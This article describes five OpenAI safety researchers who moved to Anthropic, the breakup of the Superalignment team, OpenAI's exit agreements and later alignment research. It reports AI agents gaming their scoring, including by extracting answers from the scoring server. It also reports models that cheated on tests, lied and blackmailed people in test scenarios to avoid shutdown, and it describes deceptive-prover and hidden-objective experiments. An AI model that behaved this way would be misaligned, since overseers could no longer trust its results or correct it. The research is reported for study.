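# OpenAI safety researchers who moved to Anthropic, 2024–2026

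## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its dissolution

Between May 2024 and January 2026, five people who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI joined its competitor Anthropic: Jan Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, John Schulman, Todor Markov and Andrea Vallone. Leike and Kirchner came from the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to research how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and dissolved ten months later. Accounts of the moves usually start with the team's dissolution, although Schulman, Markov and Vallone were never members.

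OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit with Elon Musk as its main funder. By May 2026 it was valued at $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, a commercial rival that makes the Claude models, after leaving in 2020 and 2021. Among them was Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research. Anthropic describes its focus as the responsible use of AI, according to heise online's report on Schulman's move, *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman goes on sabbatical*.

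### The programme of July 2023

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In 2023 the standard technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Leike, its head of alignment, used this limit to argue for a new team. They argued that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so existing techniques would fail for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030.

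Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI work that is too difficult for them to judge unaided, for instance by having a second AI system point out flaws in a long piece of code. Researchers study weak-to-strong generalization by training a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, which stands in for a human supervisor, and measuring how far the stronger model outperforms the weaker one. Automated alignment research means using AI systems to propose, run and assess alignment experiments.

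Sutskever and Leike planned for the team to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align more capable successors. To make this system trustworthy, they would train it with scalable oversight and study how that training carried over to tasks nobody could check. They would then automate the search for problems in its behaviour and internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods detected them.

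The plan depends heavily on checking a solution being easier than inventing one. If it is, people can accept or reject the automated researcher's proposals without being able to produce them themselves. Sceptics at the time doubted that this would hold once many copies of such a system were running faster than anyone could follow. They also thought that getting the system to work safely on alignment might be as hard as solving alignment itself.

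Sutskever and Leike aimed to solve the core technical challenges within four years and to produce evidence that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers that they had succeeded. Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined them, according to a post by Leike reported in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). Other teams remained responsible for the safety of products already in use, especially ChatGPT. Vallone worked on product safety.

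### The computing pledge

When OpenAI formed the team, it promised to devote 20% of its already secured compute to the problem over four years. Compute here means capacity on graphics processing units, the chips companies use to train and run AI models.

OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of its total compute as it bought more chips. The schedule was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said the team never learned whether the figure meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% in each. It could also have meant 1 or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Sutskever and Leike did not explicitly reserve the compute for their own team. They wrote that it would go to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and that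 they expected many teams to contribute.

Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn, the AI editor of *Fortune* magazine, that it never received anything close to 20%. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When it asked for "flex" capacity, extra chips for projects that come up between budget rounds, the company's leaders routinely refused. According to these accounts, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team published its weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023, but one source said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

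In 2026 Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reported that the team got only about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said that access worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, lost his board seat and never returned to work. According to people familiar with the team, he had no role in directing it from then on. Leike had to run the team without the only member who had enough standing in the company to argue for its chips. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean that OpenAI had never backed the pledge.

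All of this testimony is anonymous. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. OpenAI's exit papers then included a non-disparagement agreement, and former employees who broke it by criticising the company could lose those shares. (Altman said that he had not known of the clause on equity and that OpenAI had never enforced it.) The sources may well have had grievances, but they agreed with one another on the main point, Leike complained publicly of the same shortage, and OpenAI gave Kahn no figure to set against theirs. On the most lenient reading of the pledge, OpenAI could have provided most of the compute in the final year, so 1 or 2% at the outset would not have broken it. The refused requests for spare capacity are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's four-year deadline for solving the problem. OpenAI closed the team too early for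 anyone to tell from later allocations which reading it had intended.

### May 2024

The team came apart within four days, and OpenAI spent the rest of the month responding.

- 14 May: Sutskever announced that he was leaving. Within hours Leike posted "I resigned", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*. Jakub Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist.
- 17 May: Leike explained himself in a series of posts, charging that safety had lost out to products. The same day Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research, according to Goldman (2024). Altman posted a first reply.
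- 18 May: Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, published a joint answer to Leike.
- 21 May: Kahn's report on the computing pledge appeared. OpenAI issued a statement of its safety practices.
- 28 May: OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee.

Kahn dates Leike's resignation to Friday 17 May, but Hetzner had already reported it on the 15th. The Friday date fits only Leike's longer explanation of why he resigned.

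In Kahn's account, OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, after Leike left that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. But OpenAI said it had begun moving the work into its other research teams "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the company was already breaking up the team while Leike was still running it, and his resignation cannot have triggered the dissolution. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI started quietly and told most of the staff late.

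Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024), which relied on a *Wired* report.

The team's two leaders also spoke very differently about the company when they resigned on the same day. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build "both safe and beneficial" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most tasks, and he praised Altman, Brockman and Murati by name. Leike accused the company of neglecting the team's work. Departing staff could lose their shares for criticizing the company at the time, so their praise is weak evidence, but Sutskever's statement does rule out treating the two resignations as a joint protest.

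### OpenAI's answer

In his first reply, Altman agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do" and said that OpenAI was committed to doing it. The longer post, which Brockman published under both their names, defended the company more. They thanked Leike, said that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, and described the approach they wanted: close feedback between building and testing, strong security, and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* highlighted their statement that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that experience with real systems would help guide the work.

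Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theorising about future models to testing the ones OpenAI was developing. That slightly overstates the contrast, since Sutskever and Leike had also planned to run experiments on existing models. They disagreed with Altman and Brockman about how much such experiments would help with later models. Superalignment was founded on the argument that methods relying on human judgement would fail once people could no longer judge the work, and that only new breakthroughs would help. Altman and Brockman expected to raise the standard of safety work with each new model and to learn as they went.

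There was also a dispute, at OpenAI and elsewhere, about whether safety work needs its own team. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also spread the work of their safety and responsibility teams across the company, arguing that safety belongs in every team. Critics replied that a separate team is the surest way to secure resources for the work and a voice in decisions. Superalignment's history complicates both arguments. The team had its own staff and a public promise of compute, yet by Kahn's account it still could not get the chips. But the promise at least let outsiders measure what the team got, and researchers scattered through other teams have no comparable commitment.

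On 21 May, OpenAI (2024) gave a fuller statement, listing ten safety practices for the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies. Nearly all the practices, including outside testing before launch, monitoring for abuse, protecting children and election integrity, concern models in use or close to release. The company's leadership made final decisions on release, under the board's oversight. OpenAI acknowledged that it would need to allow more time for safety testing before major launches, and it promised to increase its investment in safety. The list mentions neither Superalignment nor the 20% pledge.

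A week later the board formed the Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Pachocki and Schulman, by then Head of Alignment Science, sat on it with three other senior staff. People who ran OpenAI's safety processes therefore helped conduct the first review of them after Leike's criticism.

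That changed on 16 September, when the committee became an independent body of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman was no longer a member (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The committee and the full board gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee would keep its powers under the agreements on OpenAI's new corporate structure. This is a stronger check on launches than Superalignment could have provided, but it does not replace the team's research on models that nobody had yet built.

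### The five who moved

Schulman's connection to Superalignment is the hardest of the five to classify, because he was never a member of the team but OpenAI put him in charge of its research area when it closed. He had previously run post-training, the stage after a model's first large run on text that shapes how it behaves with users. He left in August 2024, less than three months after the team closed. Fortune (2024) reported that his exit left the company with three of its 11 founders. Vallone moved about twenty months after the dissolution, from a team that worked on the behaviour of current models.

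| Person | Team at OpenAI | In Superalignment? | Left OpenAI | Joined Anthropic | Role at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Superalignment (co-leader) | Yes | May 2024 | May 2024 | Leads alignment research |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Superalignment | Yes | 2024 | 2024 | Alignment researcher |
| John Schulman | Post-training, then Head of Alignment Science | No | August 2024 | August 2024 | Alignment researcher, until February 2025 |
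| Todor Markov | Safety research | No | 2024 | 2024 | Researcher |
| Andrea Vallone | Model policy (head) | No | End of 2025 | January 2026 | Alignment researcher |

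## Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner: continuing the research at Anthropic

In his posts of 17 May 2024, Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities, its allocation of computing power and its safety culture. Some of these complaints are easier to check than others.

Leike wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for alignment research. Quartz quoted him as saying that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's "core priorities" for some time, until they reached "a breaking point". He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring, alignment and effects on society, and he doubted that the company was on course to get these right. Outsiders had no way to test his judgement of how much effort was enough.

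Leike's complaint about computing power was milder than what Kahn's sources said a few days later. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, but he gave no figure and did not mention the 20% pledge. He dated the trouble to the previous few months. This fits better with the sources who said access worsened after the November 2023 board crisis than with the one who said the shortage had always existed.

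His best-known complaint was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years. It is the hardest of his complaints to verify because he named no specific launch or skipped procedure. But he made it when departing critics still risked losing their shares, which gives it more weight than an ordinary farewell message. In his closing appeal, quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), he asked his colleagues to bring about the cultural change themselves. He did not urge them to follow him out.

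### The team at Anthropic

On 28 May Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". His new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, wrote that the job sounded almost identical to his old one. TechCrunch, citing one unnamed source, reported that Leike would report to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and that Anthropic's existing scalable oversight researchers would move under Leike.

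Lazzaro saw the hire as a sign that a company's safety record was starting to matter in recruitment. That is plausible in Leike's case, given what he had just written. But Anthropic was also selling frontier models and had recently secured $4 billion from Amazon. Leike objected to how OpenAI set its priorities, and his choice of employer suggests that he did not object to a commercial company building such models.

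Accounts differ on who leads alignment research at Anthropic. On his homepage, Leike described himself as co-leading the Alignment Science team. In September 2026, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger leads alignment science there. Ali (2026), covering the same events, called Hubinger Head of Alignment Stress-Testing, a narrower post. Most likely, Hubinger runs one team within a larger group that Leike still co-leads, though Leike's title after mid-2026 is unconfirmed.

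### Kirchner and Izmailov

Kirchner's move attracted far less attention. Before turning to AI, he was a neuroscientist who studied how the visual cortex develops. Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner* credits him with work on weak-to-strong generalization, the GPT-4 technical report, and methods for watermarking and detecting AI-written text. He moved to Anthropic in 2024, but the biography gives neither the month nor a reason, so his departure is not evidence for Leike's criticism.

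He later co-authored Anthropic's study on auditing language models for hidden objectives. Researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, then had separate teams try to discover it. Sutskever and Leike had planned tests of this kind for Superalignment in 2023.

Pavel Izmailov, who worked with both men on weak-to-strong generalization at OpenAI, also went to Anthropic. His CV lists work on scalable oversight there. For a time he listed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as his next employer on his homepage, but he later replaced it with Anthropic, so it is unclear whether he ever worked at xAI.

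### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in December 2023, with Leike and Sutskever among the twelve authors. In their experiments, a small model supervised a large one, as a stand-in for a human supervising a superintelligence.

They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which showed how well it could do with perfect supervision. This last score is the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from the weak supervisor to the ceiling that the large model covers:

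PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right, the large model trained on its labels gets 74%, and the large model trained on correct labels gets 80%. The PGR is (74 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.7. A score of 0 means that the large model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it does as well as it would have with correct labels. The measure becomes unstable when the two models are close in ability. If the gap is only two points, one point of noise shifts the result by 0.5.

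The large models usually outperformed their supervisors, but by very different margins. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. Recovery rose to nearly 80% after the researchers added a term to the training objective that encouraged the large model to keep its own confident answers when the weak labels contradicted them. On chess puzzles, recovery fell towards zero when the supervisor was much smaller than the student. Simple training on weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. This low recovery matters for alignment because companies use such models to shape how their products behave.

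Burns and colleagues acknowledged two ways their set-up might be easier than the real problem. The large models had already been trained on a great deal of human writing about such tasks, so the weak labels may only have drawn out what the models had already learned. A superhuman model would need to apply abilities that no person has described in writing. It might also be very good at predicting human mistakes, so training on human labels could teach it to reproduce them.

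### Prover-verifier games

Weak-to-strong training is meant to limit the damage from the mistakes a supervisor will make. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen, Edwards and colleagues, again including Leike, instead tried to make the stronger model's work easier to check. OpenAI published the paper in July 2024, two months after Leike left.

The experiment used grade-school maths problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model acted as either a helpful prover, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, or a deceptive prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. After each round of training, the researchers retrained the verifier on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones. This made it harder to fool, so the provers had to adapt.

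The researchers then gave solutions to people with limited time to check them. As training went on, these people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, although they had played no part in the training. Training a model only to reach correct answers made its solutions harder for people to assess. Making solutions easier to check also made them somewhat less accurate. People got worse at judging the deceptive prover's solutions, so the same game also produced a model better at misleading them. Training the verifier also required problems with known answers.

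### Leike's case for optimism

By 2026 Leike was more hopeful than he had ever been. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls being nervous enough in 2025 to write an internal memo at Anthropic. Companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and the resulting models worried him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of these models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. He concedes that the memo "didn't age well".

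Leike's evidence comes from automated auditing, in which one AI model puts another into tempting or hostile situations and a third grades how the tested model behaves. On this measure Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much better aligned than Claude models from six months earlier, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Leike attributes much of the progress at Anthropic to simple changes in training data. A model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, but he reports that when Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, the final model was also less misaligned. He calls auditing the best measure available but "very imperfect".

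Leike writes that aligning superintelligence, the problem Superalignment was meant to solve, remains unsolved. He says researchers still work "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. His team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where no clear score separates good work from bad, but made little progress.

He remains optimistic because he thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align superintelligence themselves. Since this model would be roughly at human level, they could still follow its work, and if people are capable of aligning superintelligence, the model should be too. He thinks Claude is getting close to that level. By the end of 2025 it was writing almost all of his team's research code, and in an informal poll,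 alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

This is the 2023 plan, supported by two and a half more years of evidence, but that evidence does not address one weakness. A reader replying to the post pointed out that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes. Thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, which could affect every part of the research. Leike himself warns that AI capabilities may advance too fast for the automated researchers to finish their work.

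Hubinger shares part of this assessment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he judges most current models to be fairly well aligned, and he thanks Leike among others for comments. But in September 2026, according to Stanciuc, he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. He and Leike disagree less about the state of the science than about whether building an automated researcher and handing it the problem counts as a plan.

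### Automating the weak-to-strong problem

Leike and Kirchner had by then helped test a small version of that idea. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem from the 2023 paper and asked them to find better training methods. Their main experiment used chat preferences, the kind of task on which weak-to-strong training had performed poorly at OpenAI. The work came partly out of Anthropic's Fellows Program, and the company published a summary in April 2026.

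The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated workspace where it could propose ideas, write code, train models and analyse the results. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR score. The weak supervisor and the strong student were both small open Qwen models. The supervisor had about 0.5 billion parameters and the student about 4 billion.

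To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined working time at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The result is striking, but the comparison was uneven. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, and the researchers were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones.

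Some human direction helped the agents. The researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these prompts, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. A fixed workflow made them perform worse because it led them to run full experiments before using small tests to check whether an idea was sound.

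The agents also looked for ways around the problem. On maths questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see which worked, or grouped solutions by the model that had written them and learned which groups tended to be correct. Some retrained with many random starting values and kept the result that happened to score best. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose.

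The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test data into practice data. The 0.97 figure is therefore probably somewhat inflated, and performance on other tasks is a better guide to what the agents discovered.

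On those tasks, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made coding results worse, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was poor on code.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems with which Anthropic trains its products. It estimates when the weak supervisor is likely to be wrong, partly by comparing its labels with the strong model's own answers, and corrects the labels before training. The method improved the result by half a point, which is within noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the strong model's answers too crudely for the corrections to work. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but by the researchers' own account it had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. No one has reported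 a trial at that scale of the method that reached 0.97.

### From finding methods to fixing models

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from this stand-in problem to faults that models actually show. Leike was not an author. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

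The researchers also collected ideas for repairing seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They found cheating in 2.4% of the methods, mostly agents repeating the same training to get a higher score by chance. The repairs may also have had side effects. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by around ten points in half of them, but the test was too small to distinguish such drops from chance, so the repairs still passed.

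Another experiment came closer to Superalignment's original aim of using one model to align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples raised that version's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, and the researchers did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The two models were also nearly equal in ability, at 156 and 158 on the index the researchers used, so the experiment barely tested whether a model can align a more capable one.

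## John Schulman and Todor Markov: two opposite accounts of OpenAI

John Schulman, who took over alignment research at OpenAI after Leike, soon followed him to Anthropic but did not share his complaint. Schulman wrote in August 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had backed alignment research. In April 2025, Todor Markov, another former OpenAI researcher at Anthropic, told a federal court that he believed Altman had lied to employees and that OpenAI had used its founding promises as a facade.

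### Schulman at OpenAI

Schulman joined OpenAI while its founders were still setting it up, and he had never worked for another company, according to CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To ‘Gain New Perspectives’*. He led the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback that resulted in ChatGPT. He also helped run the post-training team, which fine-tuned the models behind ChatGPT and those OpenAI offered to outside developers. He co-wrote OpenAI's paper on rule-based rewards, in which a language model checks answers against written rules to provide a training signal.

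In May 2024 Schulman became OpenAI's Head of Alignment Science and joined its Safety and Security Committee. He had led the work on human feedback for ChatGPT, and he now took over alignment research from Sutskever and Leike, who had expected that method to fail for superintelligence.

### The farewell note

Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024) reported on 6 August that Schulman had announced his move in a note to colleagues, which he also posted on X. He wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. At Anthropic he expected to find new perspectives and colleagues deeply engaged with the topics that interested him most.

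Schulman gave different reasons for leaving than Leike had. Less than three months after Leike's posts, he wrote, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI." He said the company's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area" and called his decision a personal one. He added that he was confident in OpenAI's future and would still be rooting for his old colleagues.

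Altman replied by calling Schulman "a brilliant researcher, a deep thinker about product and society" and a great friend. In May he had acknowledged to Leike that OpenAI still had a lot to do on safety, but Schulman had made no criticism for him to answer.

It is a little odd that Schulman, as head of alignment, changed employers to concentrate on alignment. His wish for hands-on work partly explains this, since running a research area leaves less time for research. His remark about engaged colleagues could also imply that OpenAI had too few of them after Superalignment broke up. But Schulman did not make that comparison, and what he explicitly wrote about OpenAI should count for more than a possible implication.

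Schulman's account and Leike's can both be accurate. Leike described the months before May 2024, when he was asking for chips and not getting enough. Schulman took charge after the public row, when OpenAI had just promised to invest more in safety and had good reason to treat its new head of alignment well. Neither man gave figures for computing power or staff, so their statements don't show whether support improved that summer or they judged the same level of support differently.

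### Five months at Anthropic

Schulman's role at Anthropic was unclear when he joined, and the company did not respond to CRN's questions about it. By early February 2025 he had left, after about five months. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* that he was going to work for Murati, who had resigned as OpenAI's chief technology officer the previous September. Her sources were two unnamed people who had heard of the move directly from those involved. Goldman could not establish why Schulman had left Anthropic so soon. He did not answer her email, and Murati's company declined to comment.

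The startup later announced its name, Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion, according to Kahn and Goldman's *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (2026). Its first product, Tinker, helps researchers and developers fine-tune open models, which is close to the post-training work that Schulman had led at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company released its own model with downloadable weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. People can use these weights to adapt the model to their own purposes, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026).

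Several of his colleagues soon left. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, went to Meta in late 2025, and three members of the founding team returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the company's staff told Kahn and Goldman that money was the main reason for these departures. Kahn and Goldman did not name Schulman among those leaving, and Patel (2026) introduced him as the company's chief scientist in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* in September 2026.

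Schulman's later career fits his stated wish for hands-on work better than his stated wish to concentrate on alignment. A research post at a young company offers plenty of hands-on work, but it is harder to see why someone who had moved to Anthropic for alignment would leave so quickly for a company that had not yet announced what it would make. He may have liked the work at Anthropic less than he had hoped, or Murati may have made him a better offer. Joining her fits his praise for OpenAI's leaders, since she had been one of them. Kahn's sources linked her to the decisions that kept chips from Superalignment, but Schulman evidently did not hold this against her, if he believed it.

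In the interview, Patel also asked Schulman what technical obstacle might keep superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036. Schulman pointed to areas where models remain weaker than people, including judgement and the ability to check themselves. A model may write far more code than a person, he said, but that does not make a researcher a hundred times as productive. He was answering a hypothetical question, not predicting that progress would stall. But his answer bears on the plan that Leike was still pursuing at Anthropic, because a model that cannot check its own work well would be a poor candidate for the automated alignment researcher Leike hopes to trust.

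### Markov's work

Markov worked on the safety of products in use. He was the lead author of *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, a 2022 OpenAI paper about building a system to detect text that is sexual, hateful, violent or harassing, or that concerns self-harm.

The researchers first defined these categories and wrote instructions for the people who would label examples, then checked the quality of the labels. Harmful text is rare in ordinary traffic, so people who label a random sample spend most of their time on harmless messages. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current version of the model helps choose which examples people label next. They also worked to stop the model from memorising features of its training examples, which would have made it unreliable on new text.

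Markov left OpenAI in 2024 and was a researcher at Anthropic by April 2025. His criticism of OpenAI had little to do with research budgets. His declaration to the court covers what Altman told employees at an all-hands meeting in May 2024 about the contract OpenAI gave to departing staff, so he was probably still at the company then.

### The non-disparagement agreements

For years, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, obtained a copy in May 2024 and revealed its terms within days of Leike's resignation. The secrecy requirement helps explain why the terms took so long to come out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, was able to talk because he had refused to sign.

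OpenAI enforced silence by threatening people's shares. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all of their vested equity. Employees at technology startups often accept lower salaries in return for equity, and Piper put the likely value of the equity at stake at millions of dollars, in a passage quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog. Business Insider reported that an employment lawyer had told Vox it was "egregious and unusual" for a company to threaten shares that people had already earned.

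OpenAI also gave some leavers only a week to sign or forfeit their equity, according to Gizmodo. Vox reported that the company's original terms had allowed 60 days, and that OpenAI could use its control of share sales to pressure employees who objected. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff depended on sales that the company organised. By shutting someone out of those sales, OpenAI could make their shares almost useless to them without cancelling any.

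Altman responded on Saturday 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity and wrote that OpenAI had never used it. He wrote that the provision should never have been there and that he was embarrassed by it. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as writing, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

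Four days later Vox published company documents that cast doubt on this. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, and several passages gave the company sweeping power to take shares back. Other senior executives had signed departing employees' exit papers. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February 2024 and started to correct it in April, but Vox found similar language in exit papers from 29 April.

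Altman's signature makes his denial hard to believe, but the documents do not prove that he lied. Chief executives sign many legal documents they have not read closely, and Altman could have approved the holding company's powers without knowing how staff were using them against people who resigned. That would be negligence on a matter affecting every employee's savings.

OpenAI withdrew the terms on 23 May. It wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism and promised to remove the ban from its exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress the company had caused. People with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised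 not to criticise them, remained bound. The promise on equity did not yet cover access to share sales, so some former employees still had a reason to be careful.

### Markov's declaration

Musk revived his lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman on 5 August 2024, the day before Silicon Republic reported Schulman's departure. He accused them of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded. On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Markov, asked the court for permission to file an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. Markov added his own three-page declaration.

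In it, he compared Altman's denial at the all-hands meeting with the documents that Vox had published. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that, after reading them, he regarded Altman as "a person of low integrity" who had knowingly deceived staff about the exit agreements. He concluded from this that Altman was "very likely lying" (quoted by Futurism) about other important matters too. The most important was the company's charter, which commits OpenAI to making AGI benefit everyone, prioritising safety research and avoiding a race that would lead developers to cut corners.

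Markov came to see the charter as "a smoke screen" that attracted idealistic researchers and kept them at OpenAI without restraining its growth. When OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to restructure its business, he became more convinced that the company had used its mission as a facade "all along".

These claims need different amounts of evidence. For the exit agreements, Markov could point to a public denial and a signed document. His claim about the charter is partly an inference from Altman's character, and someone who lies about an embarrassing contract may still mean what he says about AGI. The restructuring does not prove that OpenAI was insincere from the start either, because its founders could have believed in the charter in 2018 and given up parts of it later, when they needed far more money. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers made a similar point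 at the 2026 trial, arguing that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Employees who had joined because of the charter might have found a broken promise as bad as a false one, but Markov's word "facade" would be justified only if the promise was false when OpenAI made it.

He told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares, so a victory for Musk could have cost him a lot of money. This makes it unlikely that he was acting for personal gain, although by then he worked for one of OpenAI's main competitors. He also distanced himself from Musk and wrote on X that the filing had "everything to do with the public interest".

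### The former employees' brief

The twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, most of them in safety, alignment or policy. Their lawyer, the Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig, filed the brief. They were mainly concerned with who would control OpenAI.

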